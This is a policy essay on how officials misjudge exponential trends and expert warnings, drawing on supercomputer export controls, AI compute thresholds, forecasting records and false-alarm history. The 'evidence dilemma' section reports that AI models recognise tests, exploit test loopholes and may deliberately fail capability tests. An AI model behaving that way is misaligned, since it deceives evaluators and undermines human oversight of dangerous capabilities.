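Almost all of this evidence comes from students and the general public. Teichman and Zamir found only one study whose participants resembled officials, the flawed 1975 study, in which some participants belonged to Pennsylvania's Joint Conservation Committee. Nobody appears to have run a modern version with legislators or senior civil servants.

There are reasons to expect similar results from officials. Advanced economics and business students, who had taken relevant courses, still underestimated exponential growth, although less than other students did. Many officials studied law, as did a fifth of the Swiss students. Politicians and civil servants are also prone to other errors of judgement. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Behavioural Government* describes an experiment in which Danish politicians were much worse at working out whether a public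 or a private school was performing better when the answer clashed with their ideology.

However, officials don't have to rely on intuition. They can ask an economist or a scientist to do the calculation, and they have weeks rather than minutes. Experience may also help. Israelis judged exponential growth in prices better than Canadians, possibly because they had seen prices compound every month during hyperinflation. A regulator who has watched one technology for a decade may have learned in the same way.

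Teichman and Zamir argue that the bias can affect policy even if officials don't share it, because politicians answer to voters, and voters who underestimate a danger will resent paying to prevent it. Lammers and colleagues found some support for this. Participants became more supportive of social distancing when they worked out the spread of the virus in five three-day steps instead of one fifteen-day step. Teichman and Zamir nevertheless accept that nobody can make strong causal claims about the bias's effect on policy. Their main example is the slow response to Covid-19 in early 2020, but governments also hesitated because lockdowns were expensive and unpopular.

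The bias probably matters most before any formal analysis begins. An official with little time decides intuitively, within minutes, whether a warning deserves a closer look. If the trend seems slow, nobody asks an economist to do the calculation.

### How to work out the time left

The calculation itself is short. If a capability keeps doubling at a steady pace, then

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level).

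Suppose a capability doubles every six months and is now at 1/64 of the level at which it becomes dangerous. It will reach that level in six doublings, or three years, because 64 is 2^6. In general, the number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the current level.

Someone who draws a straight line through the last six months gets a very different answer. If the current level is 1 and the level six months ago was 0.5, the straight line rises by 1 a year. At that pace, it would take 63 years to reach the danger level of 64. The next table repeats this calculation at other dates.

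| Actual time left | Current level as a share of the danger level | Time left according to a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1/256 | 255 years |
| 3 years | 1/64 | 63 years |
| 2 years | 1/16 | 15 years |
| 1 year | 1/4 | 3 years |
| 6 months | 1/2 | 1 year |

In the first row, work on a rule that takes four years to make has to start when the capability is at 1/256 of the danger level. At that point the technology looks harmless, and the straight line puts the danger two and a half centuries away. If officials wait until the capability reaches a quarter of the danger level, the rule will arrive three years late.

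In this example, the estimate depends more on the doubling time than on the danger threshold. Experts often can't agree on exactly where the danger begins, but a threshold twice as high would delay the danger by only six months. If the capability doubled every nine months instead of six, the danger would arrive in four and a half years instead of three. An official who can ask an expert only one question should usually ask how sure they are of the doubling time.

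### The export controls on fast computers

In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia, which might use them to design weapons. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers were improving so quickly that any fixed limit would soon cover machines that no one could stop other countries from getting.

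Specialists warned officials early. *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study, reported that the export of certain computers could not be effectively controlled, and tried to define where control was still possible. It became much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995. A second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), tested the three premises the controls depended on: that important military work needed fast computers, that hostile countries could do that work, and that the computers had features that made control possible.

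The limit rose again and again. In 1993 the Clinton administration had already raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 2,000. These were some of the later licence thresholds for countries such as China and Russia:

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
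| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The President also reported changes to Congress in July 1999 and February 2000. For civilian buyers, the threshold doubled about every 15 months between 1996 and 2002. Officials plainly knew that computers were improving exponentially. Manufacturers, who lost sales whenever the limit fell behind the market, helped keep them aware of this. The Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) notes that industry had "repeatedly urged" the department to take improvements in performance into account.

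Officials were adjusting a limit on single machines even though buyers could link many ordinary machines together. In May 1999 a technical committee told the Commerce Department that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed the figure in February 2000 and warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". In August 2000 the President set the new limit at 28,000 MTOPS, 40 per cent of the performance clusters had already reached.

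That December, Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), judged the controls ineffective. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) recommended that a panel of experts look for a better approach, because government and industry specialists agreed that MTOPS was an outdated measure. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they were already reviewing the issue, but provided no documents about these reviews when GAO asked for them. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2001), the President acknowledged clustering in his next report to Congress, in January 2001. The limit passed 70,000 that month, 20 months after the committee's warning.

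Officials then made the opposite mistake, overestimating how soon more powerful computers would be widely available. They justified the increase to 190,000 by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widespread by early 2002. Industry representatives had told them that these servers would flood the market. GAO auditors contacted the ten companies named in the President's report and found that only Unisys was making such a server (*Export Controls*, 2002). Others planned to wait until 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one, because there was little software or demand for such powerful machines. Commerce had not formally studied the prediction, and senior officials told GAO that the department lacked the resources to do so.

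Whether the higher limit did any harm is hard to tell, because the administration never completed the assessments of military risk that the law required. Defense officials said that the figure of 190,000 reflected the market and the practical limits of control, rather than what a foreign military could do with the computers. The State Department argued that clusters had made control impossible anyway. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single fast machine, and experts had told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build.

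Exponential growth bias alone doesn't explain this case. Officials heard the experts and kept raising the limit, but they didn't replace the measure it was based on. They also too readily believed a forecast of rapid growth from companies that wanted the limit to rise.

### AI rules based on training compute

Several governments now decide which AI models to regulate by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need about 116 days to do that many, and one at the 2002 export limit would need more than a million years.

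Developers of new models above the EU's threshold have had to assess and reduce the risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's law on advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold.

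California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, but a developer may move from one to the other quickly. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so if the compute used in a developer's largest training run doubled every six months, it would grow from the EU's threshold to California's in about 20 months.

Officials can count training compute in advance, as with MTOPS, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Developers can get the same ability from less training by improving their methods or by training on the answers of a stronger model. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ in two years, and soon afterwards developers could build its equivalent without coming under California's rule. A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because as large training runs get cheaper, it will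 start to cover models that nobody considers advanced.

Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The European Commission can change the EU's training-compute threshold without a new law, and can designate individual models below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027. The export controls were also reviewed regularly, and between 1993 and 2002 officials changed the limits seven times but kept MTOPS as the measure. Whether the AI reviews do better will depend on officials' willingness to question whether training compute is still the right measure.

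### When fast growth slows down

Many trends that look exponential eventually slow, as when a virus runs out of people to infect or a product runs out of customers. Their growth follows an S-curve, which rises steeply at first and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. The legal scholar John Golden has argued that technological progress usually follows a power law, in which each doubling takes longer than the one before. For example, if a technology improves with the fourth power of time, doubling takes about 1.9 years from its tenth year and 3.8 years from its twentieth. Teichman and Zamir themselves warn that treating everything that grows quickly as a threat would be overly cautious.

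This is a serious objection to the formula, because an official often can't tell the curves apart when it matters. The capability that is 64 times below the danger level and doubles every six months would reach that level in three years if it kept doubling at that rate, but it would never get there if a ceiling stopped it at half the danger level. On a standard S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling the capability has used up. At the start it has used 1/32, so its doubling time is about 6.2 months instead of 6, and few real measurements are accurate enough to reveal that difference.

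After 20 months, the capability has reached a quarter of its ceiling and its doubling time has lengthened to eight months, so an official who has been keeping track can now see the slowdown. But if there had been no ceiling, the danger would be only 16 months away by then, and it would be too late to begin a rule that takes four years. Officials who wait for proof that a trend will continue will therefore act too late if it does. A reasonable compromise is to start the slow, cheap work early, such as drafting the rule and collecting measurements, and to make the expensive parts depend on what the trend does next.

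An official can begin to work out which curve a technology is on by plotting its growth on a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth forms a straight line, and a line that bends downwards means the doubling time is getting longer. Asking experts what would stop the growth also helps. If they answer that the factories will run out of electricity, for example, the official can estimate the level at which that would happen and compare it with the danger level. A limit a thousand times above the danger level offers no protection. If nobody can name a limit, that is weak evidence that none is nearby, since people often discover limits by reaching them.

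The export controls suggest two more checks. Officials can ask whether people could get the same result in a way that the official measure would miss, as they did by linking computers together, and they can ask suppliers what they are actually selling. GAO learned from only ten companies that the expected surge in Itanium server sales had not happened. Officials can also write down what the trend implies for the next six months and compare it with what happens. Doing this a few times would give them the kind of feedback that reduced people's errors in the experiments, and would show whether the expert's doubling time is still accurate. The accuracy of earlier technology forecasts is another reason to make these comparisons.

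## Deciding whether to believe the experts

Disbelieving an expert can be reasonable. Experts warn of many harms that never happen, and officials can't afford to prevent every one. But an official can have good reason to act on a warning without being sure it is true, if the danger is likely enough and bad enough to justify the cost.

### When acting is worth the cost

Acting pays on average when

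probability of the harm × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of acting.

The probability is usually the hardest of these to estimate. A warning should raise it, but how far depends on how often experts raise false alarms. Suppose people fear 1,000 different harms, of which 100 (10 per cent) are real. Experts issue warnings for 80 per cent of the real harms (80 warnings) and 20 per cent of the unreal ones (180 warnings). Only 80 of the 260 warnings are right, so a warning raises the probability that a harm is real from 10 to 31 per cent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The experts are fairly good at telling real dangers from unreal ones, but most of their warnings are still wrong because unreal dangers are so much more common.

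Suppose that acting costs $1 billion and prevents half the loss. If the loss would be $10 billion, acting saves $1.55 billion on average (0.31 × 10 × 0.5), which is more than it costs. If the loss would be $4 billion, acting saves only about $0.6 billion. The break-even point is a loss of about $6.5 billion. An official can think a warning is probably false and still be right to act on it. It is also sound to ignore the warning about the $4 billion loss, even if that harm turns out to be real.

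A second warning from an equally reliable expert who has examined the danger independently raises the probability from 31 to 64 per cent, enough to justify acting even when the loss is $4 billion. If both experts relied on the same study, the second warning barely raises it. An official who receives a letter with 500 signatures should ask how many of the signatories examined the evidence themselves.

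Officials can also wait. Suppose that in a year's time new data will show for certain whether the $10 billion danger is real. Acting now gains about $0.54 billion on average, after costs. Waiting saves the whole cost of the measure in the 69 per cent of cases where the danger proves unreal, but a late measure may prevent less of the loss:

| Share of the loss that a measure would prevent after a year's delay | Average gain from waiting | Average gain from acting now | Better choice |
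|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.92 billion | $0.54 billion | Wait |
| 27.5% | $0.54 billion | $0.54 billion | Either |
| 20% | $0.31 billion | $0.54 billion | Act now |

Waiting is worthwhile if good evidence will arrive soon and the measure will still work when it does. The first condition often holds for capability trends, because officials can check every few months whether a trend is continuing. The second may not hold if the measure takes years to put in place. Both conditions can fail for warnings of catastrophe, because the first conclusive evidence may be the disaster itself.

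### Enormous losses and tiny probabilities

The rule becomes unstable when the loss is enormous and the probability is tiny. Suppose a catastrophe would cost ten million times as much as a measure that would prevent half the damage. If the chance of the catastrophe is one in a million, the measure saves five times its cost on average. If the chance is one in 100 million, it saves a twentieth of its cost. Officials usually have no evidence that can distinguish between those two probabilities. If an expert's estimate of the cost of breaking a bank's code were also wrong by a factor of 100, the error would be discovered much sooner.

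If the possible loss is large enough, almost any probability above zero seems to justify acting, even a made-up one. But acting may carry a tiny risk too. For example, a country that bans a dangerous technology might leave it to a less careful rival. If the ban removes a risk of two in a million and creates one of three in a million, it does more harm than good, but nobody could measure the difference.

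Some experts conclude that officials should not use such numbers at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is meaningless, because there are no past data to check the estimates against. They are right that the estimates are weak, but an official who ignores every improbable danger is also making a judgement about probabilities. If a country faces 50 unrelated dangers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one happening that year is nearly 5 per cent. A safer approach is to look first for measures that would justify their cost by reducing smaller, better-understood harms as well. A system for detecting new diseases, for instance, is useful in ordinary outbreaks as well as in a pandemic.

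### How often technology forecasts come true

The percentages in the example are invented, but researchers have looked for real ones by checking old forecasts against what happened. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment that would exist by 2020. The predictions came from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

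That figure is encouraging, but the scoring was generous. A prediction counted as true if any technologically developed country had a tested prototype. Kott and Perconti also left out statements that were too vague to judge and removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available".

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) used a harder test. Each forecast had to give a year, and it passed only if the event happened no more than 30 per cent of the forecast period before or after that year. A forecast made 20 years ahead could be wrong by up to six years. Only 14 per cent of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead passed.

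Two older sets of forecasts fall between these results. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, assessed 100 predictions that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 about the rest of the century. Kott and Perconti also cite a study of 18 mental health care scenarios written in 1981. Forecasters had expected nine to happen and nine not to, and they were right about 13.

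| Study | Forecast period | What counted as success | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | up to 33 years | The innovation appeared | About 80% in computing and communication, 50% or less in every other field |
| Mental health scenarios | 30 years | The scenario did or did not happen, as predicted | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | The technology existed, at least as a tested prototype | 76% on average |
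| Fye et al. | 1–10 years | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Fye et al. | 11 years or more | The event happened close to the predicted year | 14% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the difference between predicting whether something will happen and predicting when. Fye et al. found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts of timing were as likely to be too early as too late. An official might therefore trust an expert who says a code will eventually become breakable, but use the measured trend to estimate the date.

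Forecasts about information technology did better than others in all three studies that compared fields. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for sensing, communications and similar technologies, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright suggested that the falling cost of computing was already apparent in 1967 and made accurate long-term forecasts possible. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it is a reason to give more credit to warnings based on a steady trend.

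None of these figures can simply replace the percentages in the worked example. Kott and Perconti's 76 per cent is the share of forecasts that came true, so it corresponds to the 31 per cent, not to the 80 per cent of real dangers that experts warn about. To estimate that second figure, researchers would have to count the technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, which Kott and Perconti did not attempt. A forecast that a technology will exist also differs from a warning that it will do harm, since thieves may gain the ability to break a code after every bank has stopped using it.

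Luke Muehlhauser, who had worked on MIRI's 2013 study of policy-makers, later tried to learn from such records and was largely disappointed. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists the obstacles he found. One prediction from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Researchers also seldom had a simple forecasting method to compare them with, which matters because a forecaster can get a perfect score by predicting only what everyone already expects.

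A tournament that began in 2022 avoided several of these problems by fixing the questions in advance and asking for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. The 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters (people with very good records of predicting events). Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given an 8.6 per cent chance of this happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. The median specialist expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed about 10,000.

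An official can reduce these errors by combining forecasts, but not by assuming that experts always exaggerate or always play things down. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Individual participants also failed to beat a formula that continued the existing trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. An official who has plotted a trend properly may therefore have a forecast as good as a single expert's, at least for the next few years.

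### How common are false alarms?

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called government overreactions to imaginary dangers, and concluded that only four were false alarms. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including the effects of mobile phones, the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had considered only one of several possible harms, or the problem was that reducing one risk would increase another.

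The four genuine cases of false alarm were all American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to do more damage than it did. In 1977 the government required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes cancer in rats but apparently not in people. For years, regulators were reluctant to approve the use of radiation to kill germs in food. The most expensive mistake was the swine flu programme of 1976.

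In January 1976, a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and scientists believed that new strains of flu had always caused major epidemics. Leading experts met President Ford and voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population, and Ford asked Congress for $135 million. "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it," he said later. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome in the population as a whole, including six deaths.

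Ford's decision looks better under the cost rule than in hindsight. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 7 per cent. Lawsuits and state spending eventually raised the cost to roughly $225 million, but that would have raised the break-even chance only to about 12 per cent. Officials more clearly erred by neglecting a cheaper way to wait. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. The committee never properly discussed the idea, although some members objected in private that distributing the vaccine would then take too long.

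Hansen and Tickner's count is probably too low, because they included a case only if regulators had acted and scientists were at least 67 per cent confident that the suspected risk did not exist. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group critical of environmental regulation, complained in an article published by the Cambridge Network that this definition excludes campaigns over unreal dangers unless a regulator responds. For example, large studies found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but British parents had already become less willing to vaccinate their children. Because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, Hansen and Tickner classed the scare as an "unregulated alarm". The Scientific Alliance wrongly said that Hansen and Tickner considered the science unsettled, but its broader complaint was fair.

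The review also can't show how common false alarms are among all warnings. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles by people looking for examples of overreaction. Hansen and Tickner showed that many of these cases were poor examples, which is useful to know when somebody cites them. They also concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but that would require a fair sample of both.

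Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources. He took them from a list that another researcher had published in the 1970s. With a further generation of evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings (58 per cent) valid and 13 mistaken, though the list could include only warnings that had caused a public controversy. Even so, this record gives officials good reason to ask questions before they act, but not to dismiss warnings routinely.

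Officials often have options between banning something and leaving it alone, and one that costs little can be worth taking even when the warning is doubtful. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat from botulism, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. US regulators kept nitrites legal, but in 1978 they required bacon producers to use less and to add a form of vitamin C, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the government starting to monitor bacon, nearly all of it was free of detectable levels of the chemicals.

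### Why rejected warnings seem so accurate

People mainly remember the rejected warnings that proved right. Suppose officials reject all 260 warnings in the worked example, and historians later write about 90 per cent of the 80 that were right and 5 per cent of the 180 that were wrong. Readers will see 72 correct warnings and 9 false ones, and will conclude that rejected experts are right 89 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 31 per cent.

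Brooksley Born's warning about derivatives is famous because of the financial crisis that followed ten years later. If the market had shrunk quietly, few people would now know that the CFTC had published a paper about it. The case shows how officials can mishandle a correct warning, but not how often the experts they reject are correct.

The European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings, published in 2001, contained only cases in which officials acted too late. Its editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the year 2000 computer problem as a candidate for later study. That example points to the opposite bias, because when officials heed a warning and prevent the harm, people may conclude there was never any danger.

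Better evidence would require a list that records each warning when experts make it, with a date and a probability. Someone would then have to check every entry, including the forgotten ones. Officials could start such a list cheaply, but it would take a decade or more to reveal much about long-term warnings.

### How officials judge the source

Officials can rarely check a technical claim themselves, so they look for clues about the person making it. Mazur found that valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions than from government agents or campaign groups, and more often when other health scares were not in the news. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was valid. These clues are useful but unreliable. Rachel Carson was working as a writer rather than a research scientist when she warned about DDT, and her warning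 appeared soon after other widely reported scares.

When experts disagree, their past accuracy may not settle whom to believe. *The Extinction Tournament*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed about catastrophic risks after debating them with money at stake. The organisers had hoped they would come to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute later found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. An official can choose between experts on a capability trend by comparing their forecasts with recent results, but this test has so far been little help with catastrophic risks.

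Commercial interests make officials suspicious, often with good reason. The investor Marc Andreessen has called some of the people who warn about AI "self-interested opportunists", arguing that company bosses would profit from rules that kept competitors out. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, its warning is not evidence of danger, and the probability in the worked example stays at 10 per cent. The warning may still be true, since a company can profit from telling the truth. Companies also have reasons to deny danger. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some industries recruited well-known scientists to cast doubt on evidence against their products.

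A warning deserves more weight when the expert has something to lose by giving it. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 over fears about the technology, which makes a commercial motive less plausible. His departure shows that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. Warnings are harder to judge when officials depend on companies for technical advice, as they often do with AI.

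Party loyalty can also affect whom officials believe. In 1976 two Democratic members of Congress criticised a Republican president's swine flu programme, but concentrated on the profits that vaccine manufacturers might make. A stronger objection was that when British researchers deliberately infected six volunteers with the virus, only four developed even minor symptoms. An official would have had some justification for dismissing the critics as partisan, but could easily have overlooked the scientific case against the programme by doing so.

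Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion. The Danish politicians who misjudged schools when the figures clashed with their ideology are an example. In that experiment, which the Behavioural Insights Team describes, giving them more evidence increased the influence of their existing views. Similarly, a politician who dislikes regulation might find faults in a sound warning, and one who distrusts technology companies might accept a weak one. The experiment used simple figures on a familiar political issue, and the effect may be smaller for a new technology on which parties have not yet taken sides.

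Before seeing the results of a study, officials could write down which findings would make them more worried and which would make them less worried. They would then find it harder to reject the study merely because they disliked the answer.

### Disagreements about history

Experts can accept the same technical facts about AI and still disagree about its future, because they have different beliefs about how technology develops. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the participants in this debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the two camps disagree about whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether technological progress will speed up, continue steadily or stall.

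The dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows how much can depend on the third question. They agree that individual technologies follow S-curves. Kurzweil expects each technology to give way to another that grows faster, so that overall progress remains exponential. Modis thinks overall progress will level off too. Each can fit a curve to the past that supports his view, and both approaches have produced mistakes. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction, among other trends, to predict that the pace of progress would approach infinity by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent of the population, but use in the United States has since passed 90 per cent.

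Surveys of experts don't filter out these beliefs. Fisher and Severini point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys in which about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveyors themselves. Attendees are probably more inclined than most to expect advanced AI. An official who sees only the median answer can't tell how much of it reflects technical knowledge rather than a theory of history.

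Fisher and Severini go too far when they suggest that these questions may never have scientific answers. Some parts of the dispute have become questions of fact. Whether AI could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad was still a matter of opinion when they wrote in January 2025, but the answer was known by the end of July. Their argument still applies to predictions several decades ahead, which is a reason for officials to ask experts which past technology they have in mind and what would persuade them that AI is developing differently.

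They also identify a danger in believing too readily. Companies and governments that think powerful AI is inevitable have a reason to build it before their rivals do, which makes it more likely to arrive. An official's belief about a warning can therefore affect whether it comes true, which the simple cost rule doesn't account for.

### Why some experts keep quiet

Officials can judge only the warnings they receive. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with a total of 5,342 participants. The studies found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large dangers because they expect others to blame them for wasting money if nothing happens, which is the most likely outcome when the risk is, for example, 5 per cent.

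In one study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Participants rated their willingness to warn at 5.25 out of 7 if they could stay anonymous, but at 4.56 if the public would know their names.

Another study compared a 1 per cent chance of a storm that would kill 100 million people with a 99 per cent chance of one that would kill a million. The expected number of deaths is about the same. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to keep their names off the warning about the unlikely storm than off the warning about the likely one. Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity in either case.

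Officials showed the same reluctance. Caviola and colleagues asked 498 elected members of US local governments to imagine warning the public of either a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million in revenue or a 99 per cent chance of losing $1 million. The officials preferred anonymity more strongly when warning of the unlikely loss, although the difference was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Researchers in a sample of 500 who work on AI also worried more about criticism when they imagined warning of an unlikely, severe AI risk than of a likely, moderate one.

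These fears seem justified. Even judges and lawyers considered a warning less justifiable if the danger had not occurred, although the expert had the same information in both cases. However, the participants were responding to imaginary situations. Real experts may speak out because they feel a duty to, or stay silent because their employer would fire them, and the studies did not measure either influence.

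This reluctance makes silence less reassuring. In the worked example, a feared harm has only a 2.7 per cent chance of being real if experts have not warned about it. If fear of blame stops half of all warnings, whether right or wrong, that chance rises to 6.9 per cent, while the chance that a harm is real after a warning stays at 31 per cent. Officials who publicly ridicule experts after a false alarm may therefore discourage other experts from warning them about real dangers.

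Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously. This could bring in more warnings, but it would also hide information officials use to judge a source, such as a financial interest in the outcome. A trusted body could partly solve this by checking an expert's qualifications and interests and withholding only the name. Officials could also regularly ask experts about all the dangers they see, including unlikely ones, so that nobody has to volunteer an alarming opinion.

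Experts can also protect themselves by giving a probability. Participants put less blame for a false alarm on people who had said beforehand that the danger was unlikely but worth addressing. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found people were more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that included a probability. Officials also need a probability to apply the cost rule, and a statement such as "experts are concerned" does not provide one.

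### The evidence dilemma

Choosing between acting and waiting is especially difficult when a technology changes faster than researchers can study it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and difficult to assess. Officials who act too early may adopt measures that don't work and are hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, which doesn't recommend particular policies.

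Waiting also has less value if the evidence doesn't improve. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected until after a model's release. In the earlier example, a year's delay was worthwhile partly because it would reveal for certain whether the danger was real. If officials can't trust the test at the end of the year, they lose time and may learn very little.

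Several AI companies faced a version of this problem in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would give beginners meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies added safeguards without waiting for proof that the danger was real, then released the models. Whether this was a good decision depends on how well the safeguards worked and how much they hindered legitimate users.

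Officials can also decide in advance what evidence would make them act. Under an "if-then" commitment, they might agree that if a model passes a test of biological knowledge, its developer must restrict access to it. They can settle the details before anyone knows which company will be affected, and they don't have to pay for the measure unless the evidence appears. But the commitment depends on the test, and a model that can recognise the test may deliberately fail it.

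## Who pays for acting early, and whose job it is

An official can believe a warning and still do nothing. Suppose a rule would make ten banks spend a total of $500 million this year to replace an ageing payment code. The new code would prevent $2 billion of theft in ten years' time, or $20 for each of 100 million customers. Discounted at 4 per cent a year, those savings are worth about $1.35 billion today, well over twice the cost. But each bank would have to pay $50 million and will lobby against the rule, while hardly any customers will write in support of it to save $20.

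The minister who imposes the cost will probably have left office before the ten years are up. If the new code works, nobody will be able to point to the thefts it prevented.

A former US intelligence officer argues in The Cipher Brief that officials who act on a false alarm are blamed visibly and personally, whereas those who ignore a true warning share the blame with colleagues and predecessors. Suppose an official loses 10 points of reputation for acting on a false alarm, but only 2 for ignoring a true warning, because five people share the 10-point loss equally. One who cared only about reputation would act only if the warning were more than 83 per cent likely to be true. For the country, acting can be worthwhile at a much lower probability, such as the 31 per cent in the earlier example. The warning proved right in all the essay's cases, including the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The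 cases therefore can't show how often caution was sensible, but the incentive the essay describes doesn't depend on them.

### Do voters reward prevention?

The best-known evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending in more than 3,000 US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, paid after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

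The study compared each county with itself over time and accounted for national swings between elections. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris.

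Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was followed by a 0.105 per cent fall in damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Adding the savings in later cycles, discounted for interest and wear on the defences, brought the total to about $15 per dollar.

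The margin of error on the 0.105 per cent puts the one-cycle saving between about $1.60 and $13 per dollar spent, so even the low end is above the cost. The saving is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably save less if governments had already built the most urgent ones.

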